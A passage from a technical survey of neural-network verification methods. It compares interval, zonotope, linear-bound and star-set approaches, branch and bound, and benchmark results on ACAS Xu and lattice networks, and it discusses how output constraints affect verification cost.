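where z is now its centre and the columns of G are its generators. An affine layer multiplies the centre and the generators by the weights, which is exact. A ReLU that could be active or inactive is not affine, so the verifier approximates it by an affine function and adds a new generator for the error. The number of generators therefore grows with the number of such neurons.

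The range of any mixture can be read directly from the generators. The i-th generator gᵢ changes c·y by at most |c·gᵢ| in either direction, so the range is

c·z ± Σ |c·gᵢ|.

If a verifier encloses the network's outputs in a zonotope with generator matrix G, the bounds on a single output are its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G. For a constraint that mixes outputs, the verifier first multiplies the constraint's coefficient vector c by G, then sums the absolute values. According to *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025), enclosing the outputs of a network with κ layers takes time of order κq³, where q is the number of generators. Checking p inequalities on m outputs takes only time of order p·m·q.

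In the small network, the gap between max(x, 0) and x/2 lies between 0 and ½. The hidden neurons are therefore

- h₁ = x/2 + ¼ + e₁/4
- h₂ = −x/2 + ¼ + e₂/4

with e₁ and e₂ in [−1, 1]. The terms in x cancel in y₂ = h₁ + h₂, leaving ½ + e₁/4 + e₂/4, which lies in [0, 1]. The zonotope thus proves y₂ ≤ 1, which IBP could not.

The zonotope analysis does not prove y₁ ≥ y₂. The difference y₁ − y₂ equals h₁, whose zonotope range is [−½, 1] because the straight band around the ReLU includes some negative values. IBP gives the correct lower bound of 0 for h₁ because it never allows a ReLU output to be negative. Koller and colleagues note that verifiers can combine several representations for tighter results.

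### Linear bound propagation

Zonotopes use the same affine function for both sides of a ReLU, with a fixed error around it. Linear bound propagation chooses the upper and lower functions separately. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, its output is at most

u(z − l)/(u − l),

the straight line that joins the function's two endpoints. It is at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.

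To find an upper bound on c·y, the verifier works backwards from the output:

1. Multiply c into the last layer, which expresses c·y as a weighted sum of hidden values.
2. Replace each ReLU by its upper line if its coefficient is positive and by its lower line if its coefficient is negative.
3. Repeat for each earlier layer until the bound is an affine function of the network's input.
4. Maximise that function over the input box with the centre-and-radius formula.

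A lower bound works the same way with the two lines swapped. The procedure starts with c, so it automatically merges the constraint into the last layer.

For the small network, the upper lines are h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x again and gives y₂ ≤ 1. The lower line gives y₁ − y₂ = h₁ ≥ αx, and choosing α = 0 proves y₁ ≥ y₂. With α = ½, the lower bound would be −½, the same as the zonotope's. Some verifiers use gradient methods to adjust the slopes and find the best bound.

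The table compares the methods on five quantities, using the best slopes for the linear bounds.

| Quantity | True range | IBP, separate | IBP, merged | Zonotope | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | [0, 2] | [0, 3] | [0, 3] | [−0.5, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y₂ | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| y₁ + y₂ | [0, 3] | [0, 5] | [0, 5] | [−0.5, 3] | [0, 3] |
| y₁ − y₂ | [0, 1] | [−2, 3] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 1] |
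| y₁ − 2y₂ | [−1, 0] | [−4, 3] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0] |

The linear bounds are exact in every row, which is unusual for larger networks. Even so, the verifier cannot derive the fourth row from the first two, so it must run a separate backward pass for y₁ − y₂.

Each one-sided inequality takes one backward pass, whether it concerns a single output or all of them. Programs stack the coefficient vectors into a matrix and process them together on a graphics processor. At this stage, a finite box on ten outputs takes more computation (twenty passes) than requiring the correct class to score highest (nine passes).

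The difference is usually small compared with the computation needed for the hidden layers. Step 2 requires an interval for the input of every ReLU, and finding each one takes a backward pass through the preceding layers. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) note in *Clip-and-Verify* that hidden neurons typically outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. One of their examples has hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, and between 800 and 1,600 of these neurons may be either active or inactive. Recomputing the hidden bounds can take 10 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for evaluating stored linear bounds on a smaller input box.

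The bounds on hidden layers do not depend on c, so a verifier can reuse them for a box, a half-space or both. Existing tools mostly compute these bounds once and focus further computation on the final layer.

### Star sets and exact bounds

A star set has a centre and generators, like a zonotope, but arbitrary linear inequalities restrict the coefficients β. It can represent any bounded polytope, including asymmetric ones. A constrained zonotope is nearly the same, but each βᵢ must also lie in [−1, 1].

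The extra inequalities rule out the simple formula for the range. To maximise c·y, the verifier has to solve a linear program over the coefficients, and a different c changes only the objective. One half-space takes one linear program, and a finite box takes two for each component. The costs of all four methods then compare as follows:

| Method | Work shared by all output constraints | One limit on a component | One mixed inequality |
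|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | One sweep, about two network evaluations | One row of the last layer | One merged row |
| Zonotopes | Propagating centre and generators | Summing one row of G | Multiplying c by G, then summing |
| Linear bound propagation | Bounding the hidden neurons | One backward pass | One backward pass |
| Star sets | Propagating the set | One linear program | One linear program |

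Koller and colleagues measured how much computation the linear programs require. Their verifier repeatedly computes a box around a constrained zonotope, and they tried two methods for this step. The exact method solves two linear programs per dimension. The approximate method takes one inequality and one coefficient βⱼ at a time, sets the other coefficients to the interval endpoints that restrict βⱼ least, and solves for βⱼ. It needs only matrix operations, which suit a graphics processor.

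Both versions proved the properties in all 45 instances tested from ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and five outputs. The exact version did so only after its time limit was removed.

| Bounds | Average time | Longest time | Average number of subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 823.3 s | 3,088.1 s | 276.98 |
| Approximate | 1.0 s | 1.9 s | 277.58 |

The exact bounds took more than 800 times as long and saved fewer than one subproblem per instance, so computing exact separate bounds can be a poor use of time inside a larger search. The boxes in this experiment enclosed inputs that the verifier still had to check, not the network's outputs, so the figures do not compare output constraints. All 45 instances tested the same property, and other networks might benefit more from exact bounds.

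*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar difference in speed while measuring a different quantity, the error from storing a network's numbers at lower precision. On ten ACAS Xu networks, plain zonotopes were faster than constrained ones at every input radius.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, complete verifiers split the problem and bound each part again. They split it either by dividing an input's range or by fixing a ReLU as active or inactive. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes this procedure, called branch and bound, as the state of the art.

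Cutting the input range of the small network at x = 0 fixes each ReLU as active or inactive on each half. IBP then proves y₂ ≤ 1 on each half, because only one hidden neuron can be positive there. No finite number of cuts is enough to prove y₁ ≥ y₂ from separate output bounds, but with merging, that constraint can be proved without any cuts.

The running time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time for each. Replacing a mixed constraint with a single-output limit barely changes the time per subproblem, but it can raise or lower the number of subproblems, which depends on how loose the bound on c·y is and how close the true maximum of c·y comes to d.

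How the inequalities are joined also affects when the verifier can close a branch. For a safe box, it must prove all 2m limits on every branch, but for an unsafe polytope, it only needs to show that one inequality is impossible on each branch.

*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses this rule in its tests on ACAS Xu. The method verified three standard properties on every network to which they apply. The first limits the score of one piece of advice. The other two require that this score not be the lowest of the five, which couples all the outputs. A violation of either must satisfy four inequalities at once, so the verifier can finish a branch as soon as it rules out one of them.

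### Using the output constraint to discard inputs

A bound that fails to prove a constraint on the whole input set may still prove it on part of that set. Koller and colleagues use zonotopes to find the part left unproven. The output zonotope uses the same coefficients β as the input, plus new ones for the ReLU errors. By allowing for the worst possible errors, the verifier can therefore turn an inequality that defines the unsafe outputs into an inequality on β.

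Suppose that the small network must satisfy y₁ − y₂ > −0.1. Its zonotope gives

y₁ − y₂ = x/2 + ¼ + e₁/4,

which is at least x/2. A violation would need x/2 ≤ −0.1, so the verifier can discard every x above −0.2. On the remaining interval, [−1, −0.2], the neuron h₁ is always zero. The difference is then exactly zero, which completes the proof.

The zonotope also gives y₁ ≥ x/2, so under the single-output limit y₁ > −0.1, the verifier discards the same inputs and ends with the same interval. Coupling makes no difference to the refinement in this example.

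Koller and colleagues compared their verifier with and without this refinement step. On ACAS Xu, refinement cut the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 and the longest time from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, but the average time rose slightly, from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. On safenlp, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, the average time fell from 1.6 to 0.3 seconds. On a benchmark of two-level lattice networks with two inputs, subproblems fell only from 118 to 111, and the average time nearly doubled, from 18.7 to 36.1 seconds. They attribute this slowdown to the overhead of refinement when it removes so few subproblems.

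Clip-and-Verify applies the same idea to linear bound propagation. To prove f(x) ≥ 0, a verifier computes a linear lower bound a·x + a₀ on f(x). Every input where this bound is non-negative is safe, so the verifier only needs to check inputs with a·x + a₀ ≤ 0. It has already computed the bound, so obtaining this input constraint requires no extra computation.

Zhou and colleagues use the constraint in two ways. "Relaxed clipping" replaces the input box with the smallest box around the remaining inputs. "Complete clipping" keeps the slanted boundary and uses it to tighten the bounds on selected hidden neurons.

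Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie in [−1, 1] and the lower bound is x₁ + x₂ + 1. The remaining points satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0, and likewise for x₂. Relaxed clipping therefore shrinks the box to [−1, 0] × [−1, 0], a quarter of its original area. A neuron with input −x₁ − x₂ now has a lower bound of 0 instead of −2, so it is always active. Complete clipping also uses the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 and raises the bound to 1.

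With one constraint, complete clipping reduces to maximising a concave function of a single variable, which takes O(n log n) time for n inputs. With several constraints, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues compared this procedure with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, limited to ten iterations. A round took 0.0028 seconds with the procedure and 2.47 seconds with Gurobi, and the errors were similar in size.

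The table shows their results on three competition benchmarks. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of neural network controllers, and nn4sys contains networks used in computer systems.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With relaxed clipping | With complete clipping | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142,293,985 | 92,402,227 | 5,334,421 | 99 s | 84 s |
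| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 3,124,100 | 1,533,068 | 151 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4,440,252 | 2,691,750 | 2,141,288 | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping, but it took longer on two of the three benchmarks. The paper takes its times for the unclipped verifier from the 2024 competition report, so they are not a fair baseline for these runs. On harder stability problems, the tighter bounds from complete clipping saved more time than they took to compute. For one simulated quadrotor, complete clipping took 78,818 seconds and relaxed clipping took 209,504. For a larger version of the problem, only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit.

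The same technique works when the verifier splits ReLUs, because each choice of "active" or "inactive" also gives a linear constraint on the inputs. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark, where the properties compare class scores, β-CROWN completed 126 proofs with clipping, up from 119 without it on the same hardware. The average time fell from 8.15 to 6.59 seconds.

How many inputs a verifier can discard depends partly on whether the output inequalities are joined by "and" or "or". A point in an unsafe polytope satisfies all the inequalities, so the verifier can use each one to discard inputs from the same set. A point outside a safe box may break only one limit, so the verifier must either keep a separate set of remaining inputs for each limit or discard only the inputs that are safe for all of them.

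### Tightening the hidden layers from the output

Ordinary bound propagation derives a hidden neuron's bounds from the layers before it. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVPROP, an algorithm that also uses the output constraint.

Suppose that the outputs of interest satisfy Hf(x) + d ≤ 0, for instance because they are unsafe. Let v(x) be the value of an input or hidden neuron. The verifier wants the smallest v(x) among the inputs that lead to those outputs. For any vector γ of non-negative multipliers, the minimum of

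v(x) + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d)

over the whole input set is a valid lower bound. At every input of interest, the added term is zero or negative, so the minimum cannot exceed v(x). Setting γ to zero gives ordinary bound propagation, and INVPROP adjusts γ by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

The row γᵀH is a weighted sum of outputs. Even if each row of H limits one component, their combination generally mixes several. This can help with the unsafe box 1.5 ≤ y₁ ≤ 2, 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 0.5, which the small network avoids although no single output proves it. A violation would need both 1.5 − y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ − 0.5 ≤ 0. Give the first inequality weight 1 and the second weight 2, and the sum is

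(1.5 − y₁) + 2(y₂ − 0.5) = 0.5 − (y₁ − 2y₂) = 0.5 + h₂.

This is always at least 0.5, so the two conditions cannot both hold. The bound needs no splitting, and even IBP can find it after last-layer merging. The simplest proof therefore uses a mixed bound, even though the constraint only limits individual outputs.

Because every layer's bounds can depend on later layers, INVPROP has to sweep through the network repeatedly. The computation needed to refine all the layers grows with the square of the depth, while ordinary bound propagation grows linearly. For deep networks, Kotha and colleagues suggest applying the output constraint only to layers near the output.

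INVPROP was added to α,β-CROWN and tested on four classifiers of handwritten digits, with 50 images per network and a limit of five minutes per image.

| Hidden layers | Proofs without INVPROP | Proofs with INVPROP | Average time without | Average time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 neurons | 45 | 45 | 7.4 s | 6.4 s |
| 6 × 100 neurons | 38 | 39 | 6.7 s | 8.7 s |
| 6 × 200 neurons | 29 | 30 | 5.4 s | 1.0 s |
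| 9 × 200 neurons | 37 | 40 | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |

The gain in proofs is small, and verification took longer on one network. DeepSRGR, an earlier tool that uses output constraints through a linear programming solver, had self-reported average times of between 781 and 8,960 seconds on these networks.

INVPROP helped more clearly on YOLO, an object detector with 167,000 neurons. The standard tool quickly proved 348 of the 464 properties. Of the other 116, it proved 48 before the time limit, and using INVPROP on the last two intermediate layers added six more. Kotha and colleagues think this benchmark suits the method well because a violation must satisfy several output inequalities at once, which gives the verifier a strong constraint.

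INVPROP can also enclose the preimage of an output set, which is the set of all inputs that lead to those outputs. In a control example with two state variables, the output set was a box around an obstacle. INVPROP took 17.9 seconds to produce an enclosure with 1.46 times the estimated volume of the true preimage. ReBreach-LP, an earlier method based on linear programming, took 42.9 seconds, and its enclosure had 4,021 times the estimated volume.

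PREMAP, which grew out of Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska's work on preimages, turns linear bounds on the outputs into bounds on the preimage of the output constraints, then refines those bounds by splitting inputs or ReLUs. Kotha and colleagues describe that earlier work as ordinary linear bound propagation with splitting, and suggest that it could benefit from INVPROP's tighter hidden bounds.

For the constraint y₁ ≥ 1.5 in the small network, the lower bound y₁ ≥ 2x guarantees that every x from 0.75 to 1 is in the preimage. The upper bound y₁ ≤ x/2 + 3/2 excludes only inputs below 0. Splitting the inputs at x = 0 makes the bounds exact on both sides, so the inner and outer approximations both equal [0.75, 1].

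## Timing experiments and competition results

Counts of regions and backward passes indicate how much work a verifier might do, but not how long it takes. Ferlez and colleagues timed Fast BATLLNN against three general-purpose verifiers on lattice networks and reported that it was 400 to 1,900 times as fast. This is strong evidence for designing the algorithm around the lattice, but it doesn't show that limits on individual outputs are easier to check than limits on combinations of outputs, because every network in the test had a single output.

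### The networks and their limits

For the main comparison, Ferlez and colleagues used 240 networks from Ferlez and Shoukry's earlier study of the general lattice algorithm. Each network has two inputs, one output, and as many affine functions (N) as selector sets (M). There are thirty random networks for each of eight sizes from N = 8 to N = 64. The inputs range over the square [−2, 2]².

Ferlez and colleagues assigned each network one property to verify, a limit on its output, and chose at random whether it was an upper or a lower limit. To set the limit, they evaluated the network at 10,000 sample inputs, doubled the width of the interval between the smallest and largest outputs while keeping its center fixed, and drew a random number from the widened interval.

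This procedure produces mostly false properties. Half of the stretched interval lies inside the sampled range, and a limit there is false in either direction because some samples lie above it and others below. In the outer half, the direction matters, since a limit above the range usually holds as an upper limit but fails at every sample as a lower limit. If the draw is uniform, about three-quarters of the properties are false, and the samples already include a counterexample to each.

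The true limits are often loose. They lie, on average, about a quarter of the output range beyond the most extreme sample. A test with tighter limits could rank the tools differently.

### The comparison with general verifiers

The three competing tools were nnenum, which uses star sets; PeregriNN, an earlier tool by the same three researchers that uses convex relaxations; and α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bound propagation. All four tools ran in a virtual machine with 64 GB of memory, once with 4 processor cores and once with 24, and had 300 seconds for each property.

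| Verifier | Properties settled, out of 240 | Fast BATLLNN's average speed-up, 4 cores | Speed-up, 24 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast BATLLNN | 240 | – | – |
| nnenum | 193 | 960 | 435 |
| PeregriNN | 186 | 1,000 | 500 |
| α,β-CROWN | 153 | 1,800 | 1,370 |

The largest average in these results is 1,800, slightly below the 1,900 claimed in the paper's introduction. On four cores, Fast BATLLNN settled all 240 properties in 17 seconds, or about 0.07 seconds each. It was slightly slower overall on 24 cores, which Ferlez and colleagues attribute to the overhead of setting up the extra cores.

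The paper does not explain how the averages treat unfinished runs, but the four-core figures are consistent with a ratio of total times that counts each unfinished run as 300 seconds. nnenum left 47 properties unfinished, which alone would add up to 14,100 seconds, 829 times Fast BATLLNN's total. On this reading, timeouts produce most of the reported speed-up. The ratio would have been lower with a shorter time limit, and a longer limit could only have raised it.

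The general verifiers were also at a disadvantage. Most of them could not read a network with parallel paths, so Ferlez and colleagues flattened each lattice into an ordinary sequence of layers. In the flattened version, every minimum receives the outputs of all the selector matrices and multiplies the irrelevant ones by zero. They call this "highly sub-optimal" but found no alternative that most of the tools would accept. The largest flattened networks have about 67 million parameters, although 64 affine functions of two inputs need only 192 numbers, plus lists of the functions in each selector set.

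The hardware may also have affected the results. The paper specifies processor cores and memory but mentions no graphics processor, which α,β-CROWN is designed to use.

### What the speed-up measures

All four tools checked the same limits on the same networks, so the form of the constraint did not vary. The general verifiers also had only one output to bound. The tools differed in their algorithms. Fast BATLLNN reads the affine functions directly from the weights, while the others have to bound the network layer by layer.

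Comparing Fast BATLLNN with the earlier algorithm for polytopes would measure the gain from restricting a lattice verifier to boxes. Ferlez and colleagues could not run this comparison because the earlier tool was not publicly available. They note only that its published times reach hundreds or thousands of seconds for N = 64.

The direction of that difference agrees with the region counts. With 64 functions of two inputs, the earlier algorithm may have to visit about two million regions, compared with 2,081 for a threshold test. But the two experiments used different properties and input sets, so the ratio of their times is not a reliable measure of the speed-up. Even a careful rerun on these networks could not measure the effect of coupling, because coupling requires at least two outputs and these networks have only one.

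### Scaling with inputs and network size

Two further experiments tested Fast BATLLNN by itself on 32 cores, again with one output and a limit of 300 seconds.

In one experiment, the number of inputs rose from 1 to 30 while N and M stayed at 64. The median time increased with the number of inputs, but the shortest and longest times grew very slowly, and every run finished. The worst-case analysis allows for much longer times, since 64 hyperplanes in 30 dimensions can form more than 10¹⁸ regions.

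Some runs were easy because upper limits need no enumeration of regions and the search for a violated lower limit can stop early. To confirm a lower limit that holds, however, the tool must visit every region inside the input set. If the draws were uniform, about one property in eight was of this kind, or roughly 75 of the 600. Since none of these timed out, the networks probably had far fewer regions inside the input set than the maximum. Ferlez and colleagues also suspect that the random generator contributed, since it seems to produce networks that need a roughly constant amount of work once the number of inputs is large enough.

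In the other experiment, the networks had 15 inputs and N = M rose from 16 to 512. Timeouts became more common as the networks grew, except at N = 512. Sampling that network took too much memory, so its limits were based on the output range of the N = 256 network, which may have made them easier to settle. The plotted times leave out unfinished runs, so they understate the difficulty of the larger sizes.

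The two versions of the paper describe these tests differently. In the preprint, Ferlez and colleagues generate twenty networks of each size and check one property on each network. In the conference version, they check twenty properties on one network of each size. If the conference version is correct, a single unusual network could distort the result for its size, and the trends deserve less confidence.

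### Lattice networks in the competition

James Ferlez later proposed a subset of the 240 networks as a benchmark for VNN-COMP, so that other researchers could compare lattice algorithms with general ones. The competition is a fairer test of the general tools because in the Fast BATLLNN study, that tool's developers had to choose the settings for its rivals. In VNN-COMP, participants choose their own settings before the final test cases become public, and every entrant gets hardware of equal cost (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*).

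The 2024 edition followed the same rules (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). Koller and colleagues reprint the lattice results of five leading tools from that year. There were 32 networks, each with one limit, and 15 of the limits held while 17 did not.

| Verifier | True limits proved, out of 15 | Counterexamples found, out of 17 |
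|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 15 | 17 |
| NeuralSAT | 15 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 17 |
| Marabou | 13 | 17 |
| nnenum | 2 | 16 |

α,β-CROWN had settled 64% of the properties in the original experiment and now settled all of them. An easier selection of networks is an unlikely explanation, because nnenum's share fell from 80% to 56%. Better algorithms, better settings and a graphics processor could each have contributed to the improvement, and the results do not separate them.

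In the table, four of the five tools found every counterexample, and the fifth, nnenum, missed one. It did much worse on true limits, proving only two. A benchmark with mostly false properties can therefore hide large differences between verifiers.

Koller and colleagues' own zonotope verifier also solved all 32 cases, on a laptop. The gap in solved cases has therefore closed, but these counts do not show whether Fast BATLLNN is still faster. Competition scores do not show this either, because a tool gets the same points whether it takes one second or nearly the whole time limit.

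The lattice benchmark was still in the main track in 2026, with 32 networks and an average time limit of about ten minutes. All thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list for that year entered it. Fast BATLLNN was not among them, so the competition did not directly test the original speed-up. The benchmark networks still have one output each, so results on them cannot show whether constraints that couple several outputs take longer to verify.

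### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a more promising test because it has five outputs and its standard properties include limits on single scores and comparisons between scores. Its 45 networks advise an aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. The five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each output is the score of one piece of advice, and the system issues the advice with the lowest score. One option is "clear of conflict", which means no manoeuvre is necessary.

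Katz and colleagues defined ten properties in their Reluplex paper. The first four are the most useful here because the competition checks them on all 45 networks. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians.

| Property | Input region | Requirement on the "clear of conflict" score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance at least 55,947.691; own speed at least 1,145; intruder's speed at most 60 | At most 1,500 |
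| 2 | Same as property 1 | Not the highest of the five |
| 3 | Distance 1,500 to 1,800; direction within 0.06 of straight ahead; relative heading at least 3.10; own speed at least 980; intruder's speed at least 960 | Not the lowest of the five |
| 4 | Distance and direction as in property 3; relative heading 0; own speed at least 1,000; intruder's speed 700 to 800 | Not the lowest of the five |

Property 1 is an interval check, and the others couple all five outputs. Properties 1 and 2 have the same input region, but two other differences prevent a clean comparison between the two kinds of constraint.

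One difference between the two properties is that property 1 holds, while most of the networks violate property 2. A verifier can disprove property 2 by finding one input that violates it, but to prove property 1 it must account for the whole input region. If property 1 takes longer, coupling between the outputs is not the reason.

Properties 1 and 2 also differ in logical form. Property 1 is a single inequality, whereas property 2 requires the outputs to stay outside a polytope defined by four inequalities, so only one of the four has to fail at each input. A comparison of running times would mix the effect of coupling with the effect of this disjunction. Properties 3 and 4 have the same logical form as property 2 but different input regions.

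According to Ladner and colleagues, the times for these cases in the original study ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 cases, made up of four properties on 45 networks and six on one network each. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a new tool called Vibecheck each settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Because these tools solved every case, their scores can't be used to tell whether box or half-space constraints are harder.

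SuperSimple, a weaker tool that the competition includes as a baseline, is in principle more informative. It searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bound propagation without splitting the problem. It proved 54 of the 139 true cases. Sorting those 54 by property would show whether unsplit bounds succeed more often on properties that limit a single score than on properties that compare scores, but the published table combines all ten properties.

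### Comparing different benchmarks

One might instead compare competition benchmarks that limit a single output with benchmarks that compare scores. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for 2026.

| Benchmark | Output requirement | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL, remaining life of aircraft parts | Limits on one output | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| cGAN, generated road images | Range for one predicted distance | 5 | 20 of 21 |
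| ACAS Xu | Mostly comparisons of scores | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CORA, image classification | Correct class ahead | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | Correct class ahead | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The single-output benchmarks have higher success rates than the two sets of image classifiers. But ACAS Xu, where most properties compare scores, has the highest rate possible, and its networks are small. Network size and the number of inputs explain the pattern at least as well as the form of the constraint does.

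The choice of images also affects success rates. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a basic version of linear bound propagation could already verify, to keep the cases hard. Its low success rate therefore does not measure how hard it is to compare two scores.

### A controlled comparison

None of these results answers the original question, but a two-part experiment could. A mixed constraint might take longer because the verifier handles mixtures badly or because the mixtures that people want to check are harder to bound, and each part would test one of these explanations.

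To test the verifier, one can state the same problem in both half-space and box form. For a network with outputs y₁ and y₂, the constraint y₁ − y₂ ≤ d is a half-space constraint. A second network has the same hidden layers, but the first row of its final weight matrix is the original first row minus the second, and its first bias is the original first bias minus the second. Its outputs are y₁ − y₂ and y₂, so the same requirement becomes a box constraint that limits the first output to at most d.

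The two versions have the same true answer, input set and distance from the limit, so any difference in time comes from how the verifier treats the output layer. A verifier that merges the constraint into the last layer should take almost the same time on both, while one that bounds each output separately should do worse on the mixed version.

The other part compares different quantities on one network, such as y₁ and y₁ − y₂. Here the limits need equal slack, meaning that each must lie equally far from the true maximum relative to the quantity's range. With h as the support function, the slack of c·y ≤ d is

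σ = (d − h(c)) / (h(c) + h(−c)),

where the denominator is the difference between the largest and smallest values of c·y. The comparison would use the same σ for both constraints and repeat the test for several values. Positive values give true properties and negative values give false ones, and the two groups need separate results because finding a counterexample is a different task from completing a proof.

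The small network from the earlier sections shows how the result can depend on the verifier. Its output y₁ ranges over [0, 2], and y₁ − y₂ ranges over [0, 1]. With 5% slack, the limits are 2.1 and 1.05. Suppose a verifier uses interval bound propagation and halves the input interval wherever the bound fails.

| Constraint | Treatment of the outputs | Input pieces needed |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ ≤ 2.1 | One output | 2 |
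| y₁ − y₂ ≤ 1.05 | Merged into the last layer | 1 |
| y₁ − y₂ ≤ 1.05 | Bounded separately, then subtracted | 7 |

The mixed constraint is either the easiest or the hardest of the three, depending on how the verifier treats it. A real experiment would need many networks and output pairs to show which pattern is typical. It should record the number of subproblems separately from the time for each, since a constraint can affect one without the other. It should also report unfinished runs as unfinished, because counting each as 300 seconds makes the average depend on the chosen time limit.

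Setting equal slack requires the true maximum of each quantity, which a complete verifier can find to any desired accuracy by bisection. The search starts with an interval that contains the maximum, checks whether the midpoint is a valid upper bound, and keeps the half where the maximum lies. Twenty queries shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. ACAS Xu is a suitable first benchmark because its networks have several outputs and current tools settle its standard properties quickly.

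A separate test could measure how coupling the two outputs of a lattice network affects running time. Fast BATLLNN would check a lower limit on each output, and a version extended with the extra-variable construction would check a single lower limit on their sum. With two inputs and twenty affine functions per output, the worst-case region counts for the two checks differ by a factor of about 25. Running times may differ by much less, since Fast BATLLNN finished its scaling tests far sooner than such counts would suggest.

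## Which safety requirements can be reduced to interval checks

Engineers usually start from a requirement, such as keeping a vehicle in its lane or a motor from overloading, rather than from a box or a half-space. They can often choose which quantities the network outputs. Requirements fall into four groups, according to what the engineer has to change before an interval check can decide them.

| Group | Typical requirements | What the verifier bounds |
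|---|---|---|
| Already a box | Actuator limits, error tolerances, limits on separate physical quantities | The network's own outputs |
| Exactly reducible | Class margins, a rotated box, a list of linear limits, a total cost | New outputs computed from the old ones |
| Reducible with loss | A curved or slanted permitted set, replaced by a box inside it | The original outputs, with stricter limits |
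| Not reducible to separate bounds | "At least one of these holds", avoiding a region, comparing two runs | A maximum of several terms, or the outputs of a paired network |

### Requirements that are already boxes

A controller that sets the torque of several motors must keep each torque within the range its motor can deliver. Each limit applies to one output, so exact bounds on each output are enough to check the requirement. An error tolerance can be checked the same way if the correct value is constant. For example, an estimate required to be within 5 of 100 must lie in [95, 105]. If the correct value changes with the input, the tolerance limits the difference between the output and a function of the input, so the engineer has to make that difference an output before checking its bounds.

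Physical simulations often come with limits on separate quantities, such as the stress at each point of a structure. Because simulations are slow, engineers train networks called surrogate models to imitate them. Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested how well such networks predict output intervals when the inputs are uncertain. One test used the equation

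g″(x) = 20u(x), with g(0) = g(1) = 0,

where the forcing u is known only to within an interval. The network predicted an interval for the solution g at each of 100 points. An upper limit on g at every point would then take 100 interval checks.

Some networks learned to make their computed bounds match the true intervals, while others learned to match only the midpoints. The bounds came from interval bound propagation (IBP) or from CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation. Another design used intervals as weights. The table gives the results after training on 500 examples.

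| Method | Average width, relative to the true interval | Average share of the true interval covered |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, trained on bounds | 1.08 | 90% |
| CROWN, trained on midpoints | 2.17 | 97% |
| IBP, trained on bounds | 2.07 | 69% |
| IBP, trained on midpoints | 12.55 | 100% |
| Network with interval weights | 1.02 | 93% |

The bounds from IBP and CROWN contain every value the network can output, so where they miss part of the true interval, the network cannot match the equation. The bounds missed part of it even though training penalised intervals more heavily for being too narrow than for being too wide. An interval check on a surrogate therefore certifies only the surrogate, and the engineer has to add a margin for the surrogate's error before applying the result to the physical system.

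Training on bounds also hides how loose a method is, because the network can adapt to the method's errors. The midpoint results are a better guide to networks trained in the ordinary way. In those results, IBP's bounds were about six times as wide as CROWN's.

These methods are appealing because they are fast. In a simpler test with one input and one output, Faza and colleagues also computed the intervals by running a numerical optimiser on a surrogate. That took about 217 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for CROWN and 0.001 for IBP. The programs used different software libraries, so the ratios are only rough.

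### Exact reduction by changing the outputs

Many requirements limit fixed weighted sums of the outputs. Merging the weights of these sums into the last layer makes each sum an output, so the permitted set is a box in the new outputs. Class margins are the most common example.

A rotated box can also be reduced to interval checks by changing the outputs. Suppose a vehicle's predicted position (y₁, y₂) must stay in a corridor running diagonally across the map. The distance along the corridor is (y₁ + y₂)/√2 and the distance across it is (y₁ − y₂)/√2. With these two quantities as outputs, the corridor's length and width each set an interval for one output. Some shapes need more outputs than the network started with. For example, an octagon whose sides form four parallel pairs becomes a box with four outputs.

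A total is a single number, so a limit on it is an interval check even when its terms are not linear. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) bounds such a total for an electricity market. The operator chooses how much each generator produces and how much flexible demand to serve, each within a fixed range. The total is the value of the electricity to consumers, minus generation costs and penalties for power imbalances and overloaded lines. The overload penalties cover normal operation and thousands of scenarios in which one line fails.

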